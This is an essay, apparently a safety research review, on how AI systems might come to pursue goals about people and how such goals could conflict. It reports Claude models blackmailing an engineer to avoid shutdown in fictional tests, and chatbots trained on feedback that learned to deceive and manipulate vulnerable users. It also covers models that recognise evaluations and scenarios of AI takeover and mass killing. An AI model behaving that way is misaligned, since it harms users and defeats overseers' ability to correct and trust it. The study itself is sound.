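| Therapy | support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence | encourage it |
| Booking | a ticket, although the booking tool fails | claim that the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | help in deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | leave out the drawbacks |
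| Politics | an answer to a politically charged question | agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first all the simulated users rewarded it with their feedback, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many real people would prefer a therapist who told them hard truths. So the researchers made most of the therapy users independent-minded and only a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. This also happened when that information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

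Two obvious remedies didn't work well. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, made little difference to the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no worse on them than before training.

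The chatbot adapted its behaviour to the person it was talking to, as an AI with a goal would. But it might simply have learned to respond to certain cues from users with certain kinds of answer. Its rewards in training came from exchanges in which it sent only one or two messages, so it never had to plan how to win someone over across many conversations. The researchers tried exchanges of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and didn't produce much more harmful behaviour.

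Williams and colleagues also let a version of the therapy chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, even in cases the researchers had designed to make this as hard as possible. Quite often it was willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own good. Taken literally, this is how the contentment AI might reason, although the training had rewarded approval. The researchers don't take it literally, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. They suspect that the chatbot was justifying whatever training had rewarded. If so, asking an AI about its goals could be entirely misleading about which goal it has, or whether it has one.

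The experiment had no real users, and the researchers thought that a study with real ones would be costly and possibly unethical. The GPT-4o update partly fills that gap. Training that included real thumbs-up data made a much larger model more sycophantic, but OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people. In the experiment, filtering led the chatbot to replace a lie with a nudge. Similarly, according to Christiano, today's models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

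A model trained on ratings from paid workers usually knows nothing about the worker who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. A chatbot that learns from its users' feedback can see who they are and what they have told it, so it has more opportunity to learn how particular people react, though this doesn't necessarily lead it to care about them.

Developers can also reward a system for keeping people talking, which Williams and colleagues note suits companies' commercial interests. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues tried this on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. They trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep the user engaged, and used its predictions to filter out unpromising replies. In live trials, this increased average conversation length by up to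 70%. The system as a whole behaved a little like the engagement AI, but the filter produced the effect. The model that wrote the replies did not learn from the filter, so the result is not evidence that this model had the goal of keeping people talking.

### Do these tendencies spread beyond their training?

A tendency to please users would matter to humanity at large only if it appeared in situations very different from a chat. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one scenario consistently carried over to similar scenarios and often to other settings. Attempts to teach models good behaviour have had more mixed results.

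In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

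| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they came with good reasons. Conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked as well as a far larger set of examples that resembled the test. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing them, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

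Training on cases like the test also did not improve the models' scores on separate, automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some training of this kind, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came mainly from a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it apparently fell back on what it had learned from text it had been trained on earlier, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good conduct were tied to the Claude character.

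None of this work was about approval, but it suggests two possibilities for a model that learns to please people in conversation. The tendency might disappear when the model is running a company's computers, just as Claude's good behaviour partly did. Or it might spread widely, since three million tokens of advice changed what Claude did in situations very unlike those conversations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported on behalf of an Anthropic team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If feedback from users has similarly narrow effects, it is less likely to produce an AI that cares about everyone's approval. But poor generalisation also means that the values developers intend may fail to govern a model in a position of great power, where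 nobody has trained it.

Finding out what a model would do in such a position is becoming harder. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when tested. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it thinks the examiner is testing whether it can finish the job. Ignoring the warning could equally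 be an attempt to please the examiner, a means to something else, or a wrong guess about the instructions.

### Do separately trained models want the same things for people?

Rivalry over people depends partly on how much AIs' goals differ, and the evidence on current models' values seems conflicting at first.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, assigning each outcome a number so that the model tended to choose the outcome with the higher number. More capable models made choices that fitted such a function better, and their functions were more similar to one another. If that trend continued, powerful AIs from different developers might agree about most things.

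In the same year, *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, tested twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on requests in which two legitimate values conflicted. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Some of the differences depended on which company had made the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini models tended to favour emotional depth.

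Both findings can be true because they come from different kinds of question. Suppose two models each rank a hundred outcomes, from a cure for malaria at the top to a nuclear war at the bottom. Even if one model always puts honesty before comfort and the other does the opposite, their rankings will look very similar, because few of the outcomes differ mainly in honesty or comfort. Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for the cases where such differences matter. They also examined how models answered requests, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which outcome they preferred.

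Both the similarities and the differences between models probably come from training. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which would tend to give the models similar broad preferences. Each company then trains its models further to fit its own idea of a good assistant, so models can differ where worthwhile aims conflict. Models can also share a tendency but have it to very different degrees, as Gemma and Qwen did on the philosophical questions.

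Neither study shows that the models would act on these preferences. Their answers may come from a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way. If the answers do reflect goals, the disagreements between models are probably better evidence about rivalry than their average similarity. Two AIs that both want to cure malaria could still come into conflict over whether the people they cure should be calm or well informed.

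### How much can AI change what people think?

An AI that wanted people to hold a particular attitude would need a way to produce it, and the most direct evidence on whether AIs can do this comes from persuasion experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AIs were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts could choose their topics, prepare in advance and win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

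The AIs' advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of seven models from four developers in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

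People in such studies have agreed to discuss the subject, which an AI cannot normally count on. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much this matters. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

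Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

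In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking for effects outside experiments. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that is more persuasive than the best humans, so the effects should already be visible, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them.

For an AI that can only talk, then, the main difficulty may be getting people to have the conversation. An AI that people willingly consult about a subject could influence them far more than one that slips its opinions into other conversations, so even an AI that doesn't value engagement for its own sake might seek it as a means. An AI that had taken control of much of society could also decide what people read and whom they meet, which these experiments didn't test. The experiments also don't show what an AI would want people to think, because the researchers told the AIs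 which side to argue. The results are evidence that the AIs can persuade people, not that they have a goal or even a habit of doing so.

### Two AIs and the same person

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to testing opposing AIs on the same people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue either for the theory or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially in the intended direction. Arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for it.

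AIs could thus shift people's beliefs in either direction, and the change might not last. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative, and they came away trusting AI more than those who had talked to the other version. An AI that wanted approval might therefore have had a reason to promote the theory, whatever it thought of the evidence. But these AIs were given instructions, which could also restrain them. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to do it.

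In experiments on AI debate, two AIs compete directly for one person's judgement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AIs argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In this case, competition between the AIs left people better informed, but the researchers had assigned the sides and set rules that let the judge hear both. If the AIs wanted anything, each wanted one person to choose its answer, and had no reason to care about that person after the debate.

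No published experiment appears to have studied AIs with different goals about people's condition acting on the same people over time. Simulated users like those of Williams and colleagues would make such an experiment feasible. Researchers could train one chatbot on users' approval and another on the length of conversations, let both talk to the same simulated people for many rounds, and see whether either learned to counteract the other's effects on them. To tell a goal from a habit, they could then change what those people approved of and see which chatbot changed its methods.

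## What would an AI with such a goal do with people?

A powerful AI with a goal about people would have a reason to arrange their lives around whatever the goal includes, but no reason to protect anything else in their lives unless that served the goal. An AI's vision for humanity is the condition in which it would keep people if nothing stopped it. No AI has been in a position to carry out such a vision, so the evidence consists of mathematical models, thought experiments and fiction intended to be realistic.

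### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. The robot's objective is a proxy that covers only J of these attributes (J < L), because nobody can list everything people care about. Resources are limited, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

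If the robot's work settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does cover, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This can happen even if the robot doesn't dislike anything about the person's life.

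Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result alone doesn't show that the person ends up worse off. They prove separately that the robot is certain to bring the person's utility down to any given level, however low, if the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

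Three assumptions together are enough to meet that condition. First, each attribute adds to utility and uses up resources independently of the others. Second, an extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Third, each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the ratio (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i, never rises as the person gets more of that attribute and eventually approaches zero.

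Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Revenue is easy to measure but wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so they tell the system to optimise revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

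A single person's day can show the same pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has 16 waking hours and spends *a* hours talking to an AI, *b* hours seeing friends, *c* hours working and *d* hours outdoors. The benefit of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the total benefit is √*a* + √*b* + √*c* + √*d*. The engagement AI's only goal is to increase *a*, and it takes the time equally from the other three activities.

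| Hours talking to the AI | Hours left for each other activity | Total benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 13 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.0 |

At first the AI benefits the person. A developer who checked the results after three extra hours of conversation would conclude that the objective was working. Beyond four hours, every further gain for the AI makes the person worse off.

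The damage in this example is limited because the total never falls below 4, the value of 16 hours of conversation. If the benefits were logarithms instead of square roots, the total would fall without limit as any activity approached zero hours. Logarithms would be more realistic for an activity such as eating, which nothing else can replace.

But the engagement AI wouldn't let people starve, because starving people would be less able to hold a conversation. The model leaves out the possibility that a neglected attribute might help produce a wanted one. The AI would presumably allow people whatever amount of food and sleep produced the most conversation, even though it valued neither. The parts of a person's life that it preserved would then depend on what its goal required.

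Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could avoid the loss. They could prevent the AI from changing anything outside its proxy, though this is hard when nobody can list what lies outside it. Or they could keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. In the example, the person would let conversation rise to four hours and then stop the AI, because no other division of the day would be better. Revising the proxy works only if the AI does not lower an attribute outside the proxy unless that helps to raise one inside it. The AI must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must let them revise its objective, which an AI that had taken over would not do.

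### Contentment, approval and engagement taken to extremes

Soares describes an extreme version of the contentment AI, which cares about happiness but misunderstands it and ends up drugging people in cells. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. One with the goal of making them happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom adds that such an AI may understand that its programmers meant something else.

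The AI in Soares's example would keep living bodies and the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. It would have little use for people's friendships, plans or freedom of movement. Other people might even threaten each prisoner's contentment, which would explain why Soares makes the cells separate and heavily defended.

The contentment AI might not need living people at all, depending on details of its goal that would hardly matter in ordinary use. Three chatbots with different versions of the goal might treat an upset customer in exactly the same way. If the AI wants as many contented people as possible, it has a reason to increase the population. If it wants the highest average contentment, it might get rid of anyone who is hard to please. If it wants nobody to feel bad, an empty planet would meet its goal.

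For the approval AI, the corresponding extreme is Greenblatt's example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. Such an AI would leave people able to hold opinions about it but change what those opinions were. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts this as death, but a very precise rewiring might change little else. Someone could keep their friends, job and sense of humour but now admire the AI, and it would be hard to say how much of the person had been lost.

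Rewiring people's brains may be the easiest way to get their approval, but some versions of the goal would rule it out. Most people would take little pleasure in praise from a friend they had hypnotised. An AI with a similar attitude would have to win approval from minds it hadn't tampered with. It could do that by serving people well, or by hiding its failures and making sure children grew up hearing good things about it. People under this AI would keep much more of their mental lives than people with rewired brains, and could still change their minds.

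The engagement AI would have to keep people awake and able to respond, so it couldn't fill them with opiates. AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a mild version of the life such an AI might offer. A fictional AI called Agent-5 becomes a more engaging conversation partner than any human, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. For senior officials, losing it would feel like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Later, most people who are still frightened or unhappy about AI choose to spend their time on extremely exciting new kinds of entertainment. Agent-5 doesn't value engagement for its own sake, but its influence over people helps it gain power.

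An AI that valued engagement would change whatever competed for people's time, and how it treated people would depend on how it measured success. It would try to keep them from leaving if it counted minutes of use, but if it counted return visits, it would have a reason to let them go and make sure they missed it. If it counted every exchange with a user, it might not need living people, because it could run a second chatbot as the user.

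### Goals that are closer to human values

All three of these AIs want something very simple. A misaligned AI might instead have picked up a fairly rich concern for people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several ways that could go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and ask what it might take that phrase to mean.

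The AI might grant people any wish that needed only a small amount of matter and energy, in which case humanity would last until somebody wished for its destruction. If the AI kept people apart so that they couldn't kill each other, all but the most cautious might still wreck their own minds or lives with badly chosen wishes. The AI might build a small habitable world that satisfied every preference people seemed to have, including spiteful and vengeful ones that they might otherwise have outgrown.

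In other versions, the AI would control how people change. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s, when it was trained, for tens of thousands of years. Or it might let people develop but keep nudging them in directions that suited its odd tastes. It could also edit them directly, like the people in Soares's example who alter nature while trying to preserve it. Any other preferences the AI had would influence what it considered worth preserving.

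An AI that didn't want to spare much matter for people might digitise their brains, put them in a simulation and leave them alone. The first people to master the simulated environment could then become its dictators until the stars died out. Or the AI might count nematodes, the most numerous animals, as people and build a paradise for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They expect that an AI wouldn't start down this path, and that if it did, it would take a much stranger route. They use the examples to argue that there are many ways of caring slightly about people and that few of them lead to a wonderful future. The examples show the first claim but give much less support to the second, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose them to illustrate failure and can't measure how likely training is to produce each one.

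Several of these futures would be far better than a drugged life in a cell. Someone living under the values of the 2020s could still marry, argue, study and grow old. But these goals specify much more about people than a wish for approval does, so other AIs could interfere with them in many more ways. An AI that preserves the values of the 2020s cares about what people believe, how they bring up their children and what laws they live under, and another AI could change any of these.

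### When similar values lead to different places

Two AIs could agree about nearly everything in ordinary life and still want very different futures for humanity. Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* discusses why, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky's examples each remove one thing from human values. Without boredom, people might replay a single perfect experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in machines that simulate good experiences. If they didn't care about consciousness, the future might be full of flourishing beings that feel nothing.

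In the general argument, an extreme optimiser pursues a slightly wrong version of people's true values. Among familiar options, those that score well on the wrong version usually score well on the true values too. But the optimiser searches a far larger set of options, including many that nobody has ever considered. The correlation may break down there, and an option's top score on the wrong version may be no evidence of how good it really is.

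Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share a route between two stations, so it doesn't matter which one you take there, but then they split, and the red line ends up on the opposite side of the map from the green one. Similarly, most moral systems agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people designed them to fit those cases. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, often agree with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Two versions of the contentment AI could differ in the same way.

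Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, since someone would still have to explain when and why the correlation fails. Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual small differences, because each removes a whole dimension of value. The argument also seems to prove too much. If every small difference in values were fatal, almost every human would be as dangerous to everyone else's values as a paperclip-maximising AI. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people, given that much power, would do far better than paperclips. The argument also applies only if something optimises the future to an extreme. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals people would be happy to see optimised to that extreme, especially while AIs have only intermediate abilities.

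Some researchers have tried to make the argument mathematical. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, a post from the group Dovetail Research, extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work to proxies that include every attribute people care about but balance them differently from how people do. The researchers imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and values the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it balances the two in certain ways, it will prefer to serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In general, a proxy of this kind can lead to the worst of the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

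The example of the 16-hour day illustrates how large such an effect could be. Suppose an AI cares about all four activities but gives conversation ten times as much weight as the person does, so that it maximises 10√a + √b + √c + √d. It would choose about 15.5 hours of conversation and nine minutes for each of the other activities. The person's total benefit would be 5.1, when it could have been 8.0.

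The post also describes an AI in charge of a railway junction with four possible settings. The AI values three of them exactly as its developers do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. This AI would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in four, and a very powerful optimiser would then choose the crash. The Dovetail researchers stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist. Some of the proxies in their proofs are quite unnatural, and training may be very unlikely to produce them. One could estimate the probability by assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but the answer can be almost anything, depending on how one measures simplicity.

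Neither the essay nor the theorems establish that two AIs with similar training would want very different futures. But they make it less reassuring that, as Mazeika and colleagues found, more capable models rank outcomes in increasingly similar ways. That study asked about outcomes that people can readily imagine, so it would miss any differences in values that appear only among stranger options.

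### Substitute people

An AI with a goal about people may not need the people who are alive today to achieve it. In one ending of AI 2027, where developers don't slow down, misaligned AIs take control and, in 2030, kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. Five years later, the Earth is covered with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. It is also home to bioengineered creatures that resemble humans roughly as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in office-like places, watch reports of what is going on, and excitedly approve of everything.

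The creatures exist because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, a fictional AI from the American company in the story. In a note to the scene, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-4's goals as a complicated mess that amounts roughly to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and increasing its own power. That list doesn't include approval, but elsewhere the scenario suggests that training may teach an AI to impress and flatter people as a means to other things, and that the AI may come to want this for its own sake. Such a drive would explain the creatures. The main Chinese AI in the story also has some influence over the final arrangement. Its goals may be somewhat different, but the scenario doesn't describe what it wants done with people, so it offers little evidence about rivalry over them.

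Substitute people are copies, simulations or newly made human-like beings that an AI would accept in place of living humans. One advantage for an AI is that it could design them to want only what it chose, while living people have other interests and may object. Substitutes could also take fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads, meaning digitised brains running on computers, might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth, and keeping living people in a shelter would take an amount in between.

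The substitutes differ greatly in how much of the original person they preserve. A faithful upload might have someone's memories and character. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that only a few people in their story arguably died, because of the scans. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. The office creatures have no one's memories and only a general likeness to humans. If an AI would be satisfied with them, its goal about approval gives living people very little protection.

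An AI might also refuse substitutes for living people, for instance because it didn't think an upload's happiness was real. Ratings from living people wouldn't settle whether uploads count, so two AIs with otherwise identical goals could disagree about whether a computer full of happy uploads was valuable or worthless.

### Which visions could share a person?

One person's life could satisfy some pairs of visions at once. The following pairs are illustrations and don't come from any study.

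| Pair of visions | Someone who would satisfy both | What would make this impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment and approval | a happy person who admires the approval AI | drugging the person so heavily that they have no opinions |
| Contentment and engagement | a person who enjoys talking to the engagement AI all day | restlessness being what brings the person back |
| Approval and engagement | a person who admires one AI and talks to the other | criticism of the approval AI being what keeps the person talking |
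| Values of the 2020s and people edited to suit an AI | a person whose edits leave those values alone | edits to what the person believes or cares about |
| Living people and uploads | a living person with a copy elsewhere | a scan that destroys the brain, or an AI that objects to copies |

Goals about people are easier to satisfy together when each leaves a lot unspecified. The approval AI has no preference about how someone spends the afternoon, and the engagement AI need not have one about whom they admire. One person could satisfy all three of the simple AIs by chatting happily for 16 hours a day while admiring the approval AI. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, that person's friendships, work and time outdoors would be missing from all three goals, and the AIs could reduce them to nothing without coming into conflict.

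The more detailed an AI's goal for people is, the fewer ways of living satisfy it. An AI that wants people to live by the values of the 2020s has views about most of what they do, and it would probably object to the 16 hours of chatting. It would also object to an AI that granted every wish, since some people would wish to have different values.

Two AIs might sometimes take turns with the same person, who could be restless and talkative during the day and drugged into bliss at night. This would suit a contentment AI that wanted a certain number of happy hours, but not one that wanted the person never to feel bad. Taking turns also wouldn't work for changes that are hard to undo, such as removing someone's memories or their ability to disapprove.

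## When are two goals about people opposed?

Two AIs can want incompatible conditions for people without having opposed goals. One might want a person drugged into bliss while the other wants the same person restless and talking. If each would be just as satisfied with someone else, they don't need to fight over this person. Whether their goals are opposed depends on which people each goal covers and whether each AI cares how the other's people live.

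### Three forms of goal

An AI with a counting goal wants as many people as possible in a certain condition, no matter who or where they are. If it can't have one billion people, it can create another billion. An AI with a goal about particular people wants some or all of the people now alive to be in that condition, and it can't make more of them. An AI with a goal about everyone counts each person in a different condition as a loss, however far away they are. More people in the condition it wants might outweigh that loss but couldn't remove it.

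Stuart Armstrong's *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs* makes a similar distinction. An indifferent AI, such as a paperclip maker, would object to a galaxy of happy, free humans only because they were using the galaxy's resources. A false-friendly AI is one whose makers tried and failed to give it good values. Armstrong's example is an AI that keeps humans safe by lobotomising them and sealing them in bunkers on medical drips. Free people run risks, so this AI would count a galaxy of them as a harm in itself, which makes a compromise much harder to reach. Armstrong adds that some false-friendly AIs might be content with a galaxy of lobotomised humans and leave the free ones alone. Two AIs could therefore treat the people under their control the same way but differ in whether they object to other people living freely.

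The table below applies the distinction to the running examples, on the assumption that no single life would satisfy both AIs in a pair. The engagement AI gets the most conversation from people who are restless and critical of the approval AI, and the contentment AI's drugs leave people unable to approve of anything.

| One AI's goal | The other AI's goal | Are the goals opposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment AI: as many contented people as possible | Engagement AI: as many conversations as possible, with anyone | No. They compete only for the resources needed to make and keep people. |
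| Contentment AI: as many contented people as possible | Approval AI: approval from the people now alive | No. The contentment AI can make its people elsewhere. |
| Approval AI: approval from the people now alive | Engagement AI: conversations with the people now alive | Yes. Neither can have the people the other holds. |
| Contentment AI: nobody anywhere feels bad | Engagement AI: as many conversations as possible, with anyone | Yes. Every restless person is a loss to the contentment AI, though the engagement AI doesn't mind contented people living elsewhere. |
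| Contentment AI: nobody anywhere feels bad | Approval AI: everyone everywhere approves of it | Yes. Each AI minds how the other's people live. |

The contentment AI in the second row can be generous because the two AIs want different things from the universe. The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar compatibility between human values. Some values attach to particular things nearby. A copy of Jerusalem or the Ganges in another galaxy would be no use to a believer. Other values, such as a wish for as much wellbeing as possible, grow with the resources available and apply equally well to distant stars. If the Earth goes to the first kind and the remote galaxies to the second, each can be about 99% satisfied. The essay gives this outcome only about a 5% chance, and lists misaligned AIs competing for the stars as one of the obstacles. The argument still works for two AIs whose goals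 happen to differ in this way. A contentment AI that could one day make trillions of people would lose very little by leaving eight billion to its rival.

Some AIs would want their rival's people gone without objecting to how they live. Suppose the approval AI wants the highest possible percentage of people to approve of it. If two billion of the eight billion people do, its score is 25%. If the other six billion disappeared, its score would be 100%.

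An AI might also care about its rank. Forethought points out that people in a very rich civilisation could still want positional goods, such as more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If an approval AI wanted more admirers than its rival, plentiful resources couldn't end the contest. *Stratified Utopia* observes that when both sides spend resources on such a contest, they waste them without changing the ranking, so they have a reason to agree to stop. They would still disagree about who should come first.

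### How much does an AI mind its rival's people?

An AI may care about people on both sides of a border but care more about those on its own side. A simple model shows how strongly the AI can object to the other side before it would prefer a world with no people. The model is an illustration and doesn't come from any study.

AI A keeps a share x of the population in its preferred condition, and AI B keeps the remaining share, 1 − x, in a condition that A dislikes. B dislikes A's condition equally. Their scores are:

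A's score = x − α(1 − x)

B's score = (1 − x) − αx

The outside weight, α, is how much an AI loses for each person in its rival's preferred condition, relative to what it gains for each person in its own. If α is 0, an AI loses nothing when people live in its rival's preferred condition. If α is 0.5, two people in the rival's condition cancel out one in its own. A world without people scores 0 for both AIs.

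A prefers the empty world whenever its score, x − α(1 − x), is below 0, which happens when x < α/(1 + α). When α is 0.5, A would rather there were no people than have less than a third of them. For example, if A has two billion of the eight billion people, its score is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.125, which is lower than the 0 it gets from an empty world. The same threshold applies to B.

| Outside weight (α) | Smallest share an AI prefers to an empty world | Divisions that both AIs prefer to an empty world |
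|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything above 0 | any that gives both some people |
| 0.1 | 9% | A has between 9% and 91% |
| 0.5 | 33% | A has between 33% and 67% |
| 0.9 | 47% | A has between 47% and 53% |
| 1 | 50% | none (at an even split, neither AI has a preference) |
| 2 | 67% | none |

The two scores add up to 1 − α however the AIs divide the people. If α exceeds 1, the sum is negative, so under any division at least one AI would prefer that there were no people. An even split then gives both a negative score. With α at 2, each scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5.

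An AI that prefers an empty world to its present share of people wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. It might do better by taking some of its rival's people, and attacking them could start a war. But unlike an AI with a low outside weight, it would have lost its reason to protect humanity as a whole.

The model also covers an AI that wants to outrank its rival. If it measures success by how many more admirers it has than the rival, it scores x − (1 − x), so its outside weight is 1.

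### Changing the assumptions

The two AIs may have different outside weights. If A's is αA and B's is αB, some division is at least as good for both as an empty world only when αA × αB is at most 1. An AI with a weight of 3 needs at least 75% of the people, and one with a weight of 0.2 needs about 17%, so a division can satisfy both. If the second AI's weight rises to 0.5, it needs about 33%, and no division can satisfy both because together they need 108%.

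If there are n AIs and each objects equally to every rival's condition, each still needs a share of α/(1 + α), and they can all have it only if α is at most 1/(n − 1). The limit is 0.5 for three AIs and 0.1 for eleven. A dislike too mild to matter between two AIs could therefore leave a large group with no division that all of them prefer to an empty world.

The model also assumes a fixed population. Suppose instead that the AIs can make more people, and that their scores count people rather than shares. Each new person then adds 1 to the maker's score and subtracts α from the rival's. If each AI makes a billion more people, both gain half a billion points when α is 0.5, and both lose a billion when α is 2. Even in the second case, each AI scores higher by making people than by not making them, whatever the other does.

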